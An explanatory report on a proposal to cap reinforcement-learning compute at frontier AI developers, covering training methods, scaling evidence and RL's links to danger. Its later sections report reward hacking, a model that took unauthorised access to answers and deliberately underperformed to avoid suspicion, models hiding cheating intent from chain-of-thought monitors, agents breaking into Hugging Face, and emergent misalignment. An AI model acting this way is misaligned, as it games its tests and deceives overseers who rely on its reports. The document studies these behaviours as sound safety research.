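# Coordinating AI developers to limit reinforcement-learning compute and shift to other training methods

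## How reinforcement learning fits into the training of AI models

Under a proposed agreement, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, would each cap the computation they spend on reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts tasks, a program or a judge scores the attempts, and the developer changes the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. To recover some of the lost progress, developers would rely more on other methods, chiefly ones that teach a model to predict or imitate text. Proponents suspect that RL, more than the rest of training, produces models that cheat, deceive or work against the people overseeing them. Developers would have to act together because one that held back alone would probably fall behind its rivals. RL is one of several stages of training and does two different jobs, so the effect of a limit depends a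 good deal on which of these jobs it covers.

### From predicting text to doing tasks

Training starts with pretraining. The model works through a very large body of text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The developer's software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. Pretraining drives down a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, averaged over $N$ tokens:

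$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th token, $w_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^{L}$. If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative logarithms average 1.39, so the perplexity is $e^{1.39} \approx 4$. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

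Loss and perplexity can each be calculated from the other, and log-perplexity is the same as loss, so people in the field use the three terms almost interchangeably. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, does so in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The numbers also depend on the text and on how a company splits it into tokens. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its perplexity per token look lower, as Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026).

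Developers measure this loss on the pretrained model, before any RL, so it doesn't show what RL adds later. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to his figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Pachocki has proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. A cap on perplexity alone would do nearly the opposite of a cap on RL, since it would restrict pretraining and leave later training free to improve, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026).

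A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is the work of turning this base model into something useful. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three methods.

The simplest post-training method is supervised fine-tuning. It uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, on a much smaller set of examples of good behaviour, such as a question followed by a skilled person's answer. This is a form of imitation learning, since the model learns to reproduce the examples and its own outputs are not scored.

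Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does score the model's own output. People look at pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, usually by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $y^{+}$ is the answer people preferred for prompt $x$, $y^{-}$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns the difference in scores into a probability. The main model then goes through RL with the reward model as its judge. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in March 2022, with demonstrations first, then a reward model, then RL.

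In outcome-based RL, the score depends on the result of the attempt, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one, whether code passes its tests, or whether a model operating a computer has changed the right setting. Lambert, who calls this method RL with verifiable rewards, finds it in published recipes from 2024 and says it became central to training in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek trained a preliminary model, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to the base model without supervised fine-tuning.

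Training is less orderly in practice than this list. Developers run many rounds of post-training, and some add a "mid-training" stage of further next-token prediction on selected data. In a recipe that spread during 2026, the developer uses RL to train several specialist models, one for each domain, and then trains a single final model to match them. Part of the final model's skill therefore comes from RL used to train other models.

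### One step of reinforcement learning

The quantity that RL tries to raise is the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, attempts a task $x$ drawn from a collection $D$. A function $R$ scores each attempt $y$, and the objective is the average score over tasks and attempts. The model generates the text it learns from, whereas in pretraining the text is fixed in advance. The objective does not account for how an attempt earned its score.

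An RL environment consists of everything the model acts on and the means of scoring the model's work. If the task is to fix a program that crashes on dates in leap years, the environment would include a copy of the program on an isolated computer, a description of the bug, tools for reading files and running commands, and a set of tests that the model does not see.

The model first produces several rollouts, say eight, each of which is a complete attempt at the task. In each rollout, it reads files, reasons in writing, edits the code, runs it and eventually stops. The attempts differ because the model picks tokens partly at random. The environment then runs the hidden tests on each attempt. Two attempts pass and score 1, and the other six fail and score 0.

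The update comes last. A popular algorithm, GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, compares each attempt with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an "advantage" of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. The training software adjusts the model's parameters to make every token somewhat more likely if it came from a passing attempt and less likely if it came from a failing one. It then repeats the process with the updated model and the next batch of tasks.

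If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so developers need a steady supply of tasks that the model solves on only some attempts. Credit also goes to the attempt as a whole, so if one of the two successes repaired the program and the other merely guessed what the tests would check and wrote code to satisfy them, both get +1.73. The second is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

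The score also provides very little information for the work needed to produce it. Pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token, whereas outcome-based RL may give it only one number at the end of a long attempt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training. Attempts can be very long. Lambert shows a Microsoft AI chart of a million rollouts from one day of a production run, in which the median software-engineering attempt lasted 93 minutes and took 249 turns (exchanges between the model and its environment).

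Building environments has become a large expense. Anthropic has thousands of them, according to 凤凰网科技. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain repeat this figure in their survey of the business for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing.

### Where the computation goes

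The usual unit for training compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. For a model with $P$ parameters, generating one token takes roughly $2P$ FLOP, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training on one token takes roughly $6P$ FLOP, because working out how to change the parameters takes about twice as much compute as predicting the token. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

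The same accounting works for RL. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts $2P$ per token for the rollout and an optional $2P$ for running a frozen earlier copy of the model, which developers use to keep the new one from drifting too far from it. The update adds $6P$ for each token the developer trains on. By this count, the update should use the most compute.

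A given number of FLOP usually takes more machine time in RL than in pretraining. In RL, a model has to generate rollouts one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. During an update, the whole text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. When Epoch AI converts FLOP into cost, it assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pretraining and only 5 to 20 per cent in RL. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of FLOP occupies a chip for twice as long in RL.

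Generating rollouts involves other overhead too. Developers may discard rollouts that carry no signal, such as a group in which every attempt failed. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that coding environments take time to start and run, in addition to the model's own computation. Where no simple test exists, another language model has to read and grade the attempt. Monitoring also uses compute. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company put the overhead of monitoring its models' written reasoning at about 20 per cent of the inference compute it monitored, according to Lambert.

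*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) tracked the hours and energy that went into a family of language models and found that text generation dominated both in the RL stage of the reasoning models. "RL compute" in the broad sense therefore covers generating rollouts, scoring them and updating the model from them. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) argues that researchers should publish this breakdown along with the total, since two runs with equal FLOP can divide it very differently among these steps. The same problem affects any cap on RL compute, because FLOP and chip-hours will rank the same runs differently.

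### The growth of RL's share

For most of the history of large language models, RL was a small final step in training. From 2018 to 2023, progress came mainly from pretraining, which OpenAI scaled up by a factor of about a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. RL took on a larger role in September 2024 with o1, which OpenAI made by applying RL to GPT-4o. Its successor, o3, was trained with roughly ten times as much RL. But in June 2025, the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis still described spending on RL as generally small compared with spending on pretraining.

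GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less total training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI could get a better model by applying more post-training to a smaller base model, but could not expand post-training fast enough to use all the compute this saved, because the necessary experiments and high-quality data collection take time. By January 2026 this bottleneck was easing, and Kourabi and Patel (2026) described the leading developers as focused above all on scaling up RL compute.

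The figures for 2026 are much higher, though they do not all measure the same thing. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model took more compute for RL than for the pretraining of its base model. Lambert reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their compute. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pretraining falls from 67 to 7 per cent of the total, and post-training, including RL, rises from 5 to 55 per cent. Counting only these two stages, post-training's share rises from about 7 per cent to nearly 90.

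That is a striking reversal, but the estimate has limits. It covers all of the two companies' computing rather than the training of any single model, it groups supervised fine-tuning and RLHF with outcome-based RL, and its later quarters are projections. Measurements from outside the frontier are lower. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that RL took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17 per cent of the total, excluding the compute used beforehand to generate training data. The lower figures do not necessarily contradict the estimate. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that extra pretraining was the better use of a small budget and that RL deserved a growing share as the budget grew, which would mean the richest developers devote the largest shares to RL. It seems safe to say that RL is now a major part of frontier training,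 and probably the largest, but its exact share for any one flagship model is much less certain.

### Capability and manners

The growth in RL since 2024 has come overwhelmingly from training that adds capability, in which a model works on coding, mathematics, computer use and similar tasks and is scored on whether it succeeds. RLHF mostly shapes how a model responds, training it to answer the question, follow instructions, keep a suitable tone and decline harmful requests. Both can use the same algorithm, and Kaplan treats them as one stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, and to be helpful, honest and harmless.

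Most proposals to restrict RL would spare RLHF. Without RLHF, a base model is hard to use and has little training in refusing dangerous requests, so a ban on all RL would remove a safety measure along with the suspected hazard. RLHF also uses fairly little compute. In the Microsoft AI chart, the median instruction-following attempt took two minutes and a single turn, while the median software-engineering attempt took an hour and a half and 249 turns. The SemiAnalysis estimate of 5 per cent for early 2024, before o1, is another rough guide to how much compute post-training used when it mainly taught models how to respond to users.

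The two are clearly distinct at the extremes but overlap in between. Where a mechanical test is impossible, modern environments rely heavily on language models as graders, which do much the same job as the reward model in RLHF. If a grader scores a legal memo on whether the argument holds and whether the tone suits the client, a single update trains both legal reasoning and tone.

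## What reinforcement learning compute buys

If developers limit RL, they give up the capability that the additional training would have produced. The published evidence suggests that this loss is large for skills a model is still acquiring and close to zero for skills it has nearly mastered. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and from fairly small models, since the leading companies often keep their training curves confidential.

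### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) is a widely discussed attempt to get around that secrecy. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, started from two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1. Both show the model's accuracy on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy rises with the compute OpenAI used for RL in one chart, and with inference compute, the compute a finished model uses to answer a question, in the other. Inference compute grows when the model writes a longer chain of thought, the reasoning before its answer.

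Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and Ord judged that each covers about a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, while more RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The RL line is therefore about half as steep, so the same gain requires going twice as far along the axis, which squares the factor by which compute must grow. A gain that takes 100 times more inference compute would take $100^2 = 10{,}000$ times more RL compute.

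Ord checked this against a chart from the launch of o3, in which accuracy rises from about 26 to 88 per cent as RL compute grows 10,000-fold, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. Ord also compared finished models. o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1, which needed about three times as many tokens to match it. o3 in turn needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, which would fit GPT-5 having had ten times as much RL compute as o3. But Ord inferred that tenfold difference from the pattern itself, so the GPT-5 comparison adds little independent support.

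Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Two earlier studies had estimated that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, a jump the size of one GPT generation would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute, which Ord called "breathtakingly inefficient".

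Ord argued that RL had still been worth scaling because it started from almost no compute. Raising RL from 1 to 10 per cent of pretraining compute adds only about 9 per cent to the total. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, however, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that after roughly one more tenfold increase, RL could no longer be scaled with little added compute. He also concluded that RL had mainly helped by letting models make good use of much longer chains of thought, which raise the cost of every query.

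Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord estimated slopes from a few data points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. The objection about the axis is weaker, because Ord's fuller version of November 2025, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reproduces an OpenAI chart that marks relative compute and confirms the hundredfold range. Epoch AI's more serious objection is that the slope depends on the algorithm. In one published comparison, a newer recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was a small part of the total cost.

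Ord had linked RL's poor returns to how little information it provides per unit of compute. One objection in the LessWrong discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?* was that a constant inefficiency would shift the whole scaling curve sideways without flattening it. To flatten the curve, the inefficiency would have to grow during training. Ord replied that it might, because DeepSeek R1's attempts lengthened from 500 to about 9,000 tokens during training. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows with the square of the steps. A hundredfold increase in compute would then allow only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope.

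The commenter who raised the objection guessed that RL would need 1,000 to 10,000 times more compute to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining, rather than Ord's million. The million-fold figure is the weakest part of Ord's argument, since one of the two studies behind it dealt with board games. The Unjournal, a group that organises public reviews of research, noted in its *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (April 2026) that nobody had independently audited Ord's numbers. By then Ord was predicting an appreciable slowdown in 2027 or later.

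On tasks that a capped model can already do, Ord's ratio implies that about three times as much inference could make up for a tenfold cut in RL compute. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year, which would offset the extra inference cost in six to eight months. But another LessWrong commenter pointed out that RL also raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping. Epoch AI agrees that RL makes some tasks possible that no amount of inference would have, so a capped developer couldn't make up the difference on those tasks.

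### A curve that levels off

Ord had to treat the RL curve as a straight line. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured its shape directly. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) and found that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

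$R_C$ is the score after an amount $C$ of RL compute, $R_0$ is the starting score, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the score rises.

The researchers' largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, which gave an estimated ceiling of 64.5 per cent and closely predicted the second half of the run. They also fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the same first half, and it gave a ceiling of 100 per cent. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within about two points of one another.

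Most changes to the training recipe affected how quickly performance improved, but a few raised its ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it from 61 to 64.5 per cent, but increased the compute needed to reach the halfway point from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300. A developer under a tight compute cap might therefore get better results with shorter attempts, even though longer ones do better with enough compute.

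This curve may not carry over to other kinds of task. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted similar laws in Craftax, a survival game used for RL research. The individual fits were accurate, but the best performance for each amount of compute did not follow one simple trend throughout training. The study argues against expecting scaling laws for arbitrary RL environments.

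### The cost of a tenfold cut

The 100,000-hour run is a convenient test case for a cap. Its fitted values are $A = 0.645$, $B = 1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}909$ GPU-hours. Suppose a developer plans that run and an agreement holds it to 10,000 GPU-hours. The share of the possible gain that the model achieves in each case is:

$$\text{planned: } \frac{1}{1 + (10{,}909/100{,}000)^{1.70}} \approx 0.977 \qquad \text{capped: } \frac{1}{1 + (10{,}909/10{,}000)^{1.70}} \approx 0.463$$

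The capped run improves a little under half as much as the planned one. The loss in points depends on the starting score, which the researchers do not state in their text. If the model starts at 30 per cent, the planned run ends at 63.7 per cent and the capped run at 46.0, a loss of almost 18 points. The loss is 23 points if the model starts at 20 per cent and 13 points if it starts at 40. Ord's figure of about 15 points per tenfold change falls within this range, though the two tests differ and the agreement may be partly luck.

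The result depends heavily on where the planned run falls on the curve. If the same developer had planned 1,000,000 GPU-hours and the cap held it to 100,000, the loss under the formula would be less than one point, because both runs would be close to the ceiling. A frontier developer would rarely plan such a wasteful run. It would move on to harder problems or new kinds of task, where the model was still on the steep part of the curve, and a cap would prevent those gains.

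The calculation also holds the model fixed, but a developer could change it. Khatri and colleagues trained a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, with the same recipe, and it outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. A cap on RL alone would therefore push developers towards bigger pretrained models, which would recover some of the lost performance but require more pretraining and make inference more expensive.

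### New abilities or better use of old ones

A model's score can rise because it solves problems it never could before, or because it solves more reliably the ones it used to get right only occasionally. If RL only improves reliability, a model trained under a cap on RL compute would be less dependable but would still have the underlying ability from pretraining.

Researchers try to separate the two with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - (1-p)^k$. A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts.

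*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare base models with versions trained by outcome-based RL on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The RL versions scored higher when each model had one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models matched and then exceeded them. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its RL version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, as RL training continued, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

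Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved, and found at least one valid argument for 24 of them. The base model also already assigned high probability to the RL models' solutions. The pattern has held in at least one later test. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) found that RL raised the single-attempt score of a 14-billion-parameter model by 2.1 points but lowered its score over 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.

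One reply is that such experiments cover too few kinds of problem and stop before the model has really begun to explore. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, attributes this argument to the developers of ProRL, a method of prolonged training. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps and reported solution strategies that the base model lacked.

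Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *BroRL* that ProRL's gains from longer training levelled off after about 3,000 steps. Scores began to climb again when they raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. In their analysis, an update can make a correct answer less likely if that answer did not appear among the attempts. An answer with a 1 per cent chance of appearing in each attempt has an 85 per cent chance of being absent from 16 attempts, but only a 0.6 per cent chance of being absent from 512. Yue and colleagues had tried at most 32 attempts per problem, which helped slightly but did not change their result. If the BroRL analysis is right, some apparent limits of RL come from using too little compute for exploration, and a cap would make them harder to overcome.

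The effect of RL also depends on the kind of problem. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reproduced Yue's pattern in mathematics, but found that RL did widen the range of logic puzzles a model could solve, probably because such puzzles are rarer in pretraining text. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* tested this idea by controlling its models' pretraining data. RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 per cent on tasks slightly harder than those in pretraining, but did not raise it on tasks that pretraining had already covered or that were far beyond it.

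So both sides appear to be right about different tasks, and RL does most of its sharpening where the base model is already competent. That sharpening is still very valuable, because a correct answer among 128 attempts is useful only if something can pick it out, as a set of tests can for code. A customer who wants legal advice or a business plan has no such tests and needs the first answer to be good.

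### Long agent tasks

Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might teach models more if they could interact with an environment over many turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, using a 7-billion-parameter model with a search tool. The hardest questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the RL version solved 81, including five that the base model had missed. The RL version failed one question that the base model had solved.

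That is weak evidence for new abilities. In the researchers' control, mathematics without the tool, three problems moved in each direction, so a shift of five against one could easily be chance. Their comparison with imitation learning is stronger evidence. A model that learned from expert examples of the same training problems solved only 73 questions. The RL model solved nine questions that the imitation model missed, and missed only one that the imitation model solved.

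Larger projects in 2026 reported bigger gains. *Marathoner* (2026) increased the number of RL tasks from 1,000 to 8,000 and found consistent improvement on two tests of long software and computer work. *Tev* (2026) addressed very long tasks, where every attempt may fail. Its developers, at Adobe and the University of California, Los Angeles, gave credit for partial progress, which made previously untrainable tasks trainable. Using 1,170 environments, they trained a 27-billion-parameter model to match GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on the computing and mathematics parts of a demanding agent test, with five attempts allowed. The result covers a narrow area, but it shows that well-designed RL can add a lot to a fairly small model.

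*OpenForgeRL* (2026) studied what an agent learns from RL after it has imitated good examples. The agent chose specialised tools more often, and general-purpose commands fell from 22.6 to 13.9 per cent of its tool calls. It also became better at checking its own work and recovering from failed commands, although recovery remained its weakest skill. These habits matter more as tasks get longer, because one uncorrected mistake can ruin hours of work.

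Long tasks do require more RL compute. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a longer task multiplied the compute needed by a constant factor but left the rate of improvement unchanged. This is more encouraging for RL than Ord's account, provided attempts do not keep getting longer during training. Industry analysts Kourabi and Patel also saw no sign at the start of 2026 that RL's gains were running out, and wrote that major capability gains were coming from increases in RL compute.

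The estimate from mathematics therefore probably understates how much a cap would reduce performance in agent work, where base models start with less of the necessary skill and developers can keep adding new tasks. But a better pretrained model would recover part of the loss here too. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) found that the base model's capacity remained a main bottleneck. Under one reward design, moving from 3 to 7 billion parameters raised success on a travel-planning test by 15.8 points.

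## Whether reinforcement learning makes models more dangerous

Giving up the capability that RL adds makes sense as a safety measure only if RL also makes models more dangerous. Experiments since 2025 show fairly clearly that RL can teach a model to cheat, and to put satisfying its grader ahead of serving the people it works for. They show much less about whether the cause is the amount of RL, which is all a compute cap changes, or tasks and graders that reward the wrong thing.

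### The argument against rewarding results

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a LessWrong essay from December 2024, argues that "open-ended RL", which rewards a model for solving hard problems so that it becomes more capable, makes models more dangerous. It recommends that developers stay with "pure language modeling", meaning pretraining plus RLHF and similar fine-tuning that adds little capability. Developers could still build elaborate systems from such a model, for example by having it write out its reasoning or search the web.

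A model trained to predict human text does best by writing as a person would, so training puts little pressure on it to become better than people. It also puts little pressure on the model to plan, because the model is trained only to predict the next token. Its reasoning is a chain of these predictions in ordinary language, which people can read and monitor.

Outcome-based RL changes each of these conditions. The model is scored at the end of an attempt, so one that plans ahead scores higher. Human performance is no longer a natural stopping point, because a superhuman solution scores as well as any other. Training also favours whatever chain of thought leads to a high score, whether or not it honestly describes how the model reached its answer. The author feared that a model could learn to hide useful information in sentences that look like normal reasoning.

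The claim about human level is a little too strong, because text can be harder to predict than to write. Someone who multiplies two large primes can easily write down the product followed by its factors, but a model that predicts the factors from the product has to factor it, which the writer never did. Still, prediction rewards this sort of skill only where the text requires it, while RL can reward it on every task.

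A commenter asked why RLHF, which is also RL, would not teach planning. The author answered that planning helps a model solve complex problems but does little to help it write a passage that a user will like. In Microsoft AI's production run, software-engineering attempts were longer than instruction-following attempts, which fits this answer.

Another commenter thought the danger was limited because companies were using RL to train models to answer set questions correctly, whereas the classic worries concerned AI trained to accomplish things in the world. The author agreed that the second kind of training was far more dangerous and expected it to become common. It has, and models now train on computer tasks that last for hours.

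The essay is also dated because its author had not yet seen a language model lie strategically, and by 2026 there were examples. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites one from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

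### Oversight at equal capability

In the reply most relevant to a cap, a commenter compared two ways of reaching the same level of capability. A developer can train a very strong base model that does most of its thinking internally, or take a weaker base model and use RL to make it reason well in writing. The commenter preferred the second approach because more of the reasoning would be in text that people can read. They also accepted that RL makes any given base model riskier, and thought Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was riskier than plain Gemini 2.0 Flash.

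The essay's author rejected the comparison, arguing that the first priority is to stay below a dangerous level of capability, and that it makes sense to ask which method reaches a given level more safely only after that.

Which side is right about a cap depends on how developers respond to it. If they accept slower progress, their models will have less RL and be less capable, which both sides would probably consider safer. If they compensate with larger pretrained models, as Khatri and colleagues' results suggest they partly could, their models may end up about as capable but with less of their reasoning visible, so a cap on RL alone could make oversight harder.

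This reply assumes that the written reasoning is reasonably faithful to what the model is doing. Another commenter doubted this, describing the chain of thought as a projection of hidden computation into words. Supporters of written reasoning suggested remedies, such as periodically paraphrasing it during training to remove any hidden codes.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported training a reasoning model on coding tasks and penalising it when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. The model learned to stop stating the intention but kept cheating. This is a real danger of RL, but it came from scoring the reasoning text, a mistake a developer could also make in a small run.

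Where developers have left a model's reasoning alone, it still often reveals reward hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale in the chain of thought. A monitor that relied on stated intentions would miss many of the rest. Højmark and colleagues found a similar gap in two checkpoints (saved copies from partway through training) related to OpenAI's o3. On tests designed to bring out the behaviour, the checkpoints wrote about their graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. They therefore took such actions in at least some transcripts without mentioning the grader.

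### A very broad category

A different objection is that "RL" covers too many kinds of training to predict much about danger. With a suitable reward, RL can even reproduce imitation learning exactly. Suppose a developer wants a model to copy a text $y^*$, and gives a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y^*)$ when the model produces exactly that text and zero otherwise. If the developer treats the reward as a fixed number during the update, the average RL update is:

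$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = \pi_\theta(y^*)\cdot\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y^*)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*) = \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*)$$

The right-hand side is the update that supervised fine-tuning would make. Nobody would train a model this way, because the model would almost never produce the text by chance, but the result shows that the name of the training method does not determine how the model will behave.

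When a developer trains a final model to match specialist models made with RL, the final model may learn their bad behaviors without undergoing any RL itself.

On this view, danger depends on how much room the training leaves for solutions that the designers did not foresee. For example, an agent that keeps a company's accounts might be scored only on whether the books balance at the end of the month. Inventing an entry would then earn the same score as finding the missing one. If an accountant instead scores each entry as the agent makes it, the agent has much less room to invent entries. Process-based RL builds on this idea. The two schemes could use the same amount of compute, so a compute cap would treat them alike.

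The objection doesn't refute the essay's argument, which was already about open-ended RL. Current agent training, with long tasks scored at the end, is close to the loosely constrained case. But the objection does mean that compute is at best a proxy for what makes RL risky.

### From cheating to wider misalignment

In the earlier GRPO example, a successful cheat got the same advantage as an honest success, +1.73. Cheating can earn even more when the task is too hard to do honestly. If the task is impossible and only one of the eight attempts passes, by cheating, the mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. The cheating attempt then gets:

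$$A = \frac{1 - 0.125}{0.331} \approx +2.65$$

The seven honest failures each get −0.38. A broken task of this kind gives the model a clear lesson in cheating.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that discovered reward hacks during RL on coding tasks went on to show misaligned behaviour on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, since nobody trained the models to behave badly outside the coding tasks. Anthropic had taken the models from pretraining through to RL, using coding environments from its own production training (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*).

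Golechha and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute then ran a version of the experiment outside Anthropic and released their code and models. They saw part of the effect, so it does not seem limited to one company's models.

This is good evidence that rewarded cheating can do harm beyond the task where it happened. It is weaker evidence for a cap, because the harm followed from discovering and using the hacks. Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy that leaves the amount of RL unchanged. The developer explicitly permits the exploit in the training instructions, which narrows the gap between the instructions and the behaviour that is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues cite several studies in which this reduced the wider misalignment, along with later work in which some bad generalisation remained. If rewording the prompt can change the outcome, what a model learns from cheating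 depends on the context as well as on how often the cheating is rewarded.

Training without RL can also change how much a model cheats. Anthropic fine-tuned models on synthetic documents using ordinary text prediction, and the rate of reward hacking changed. Most of the change came within the first 64 training steps, or about 59 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions used in pretraining. Cleaning up or capping RL would not address problems that a model learned from text in this way.

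### Siding with the grader

Reward hacking is a behaviour, and a model can do it without any notion of a reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a simulated boat that scored well by spinning in circles. A reward-seeking model chooses its behaviour by working out what would score highly. Such a model may behave perfectly. It might see a way to fake its way past a test but solve the problem properly because it concludes that the grader would notice.

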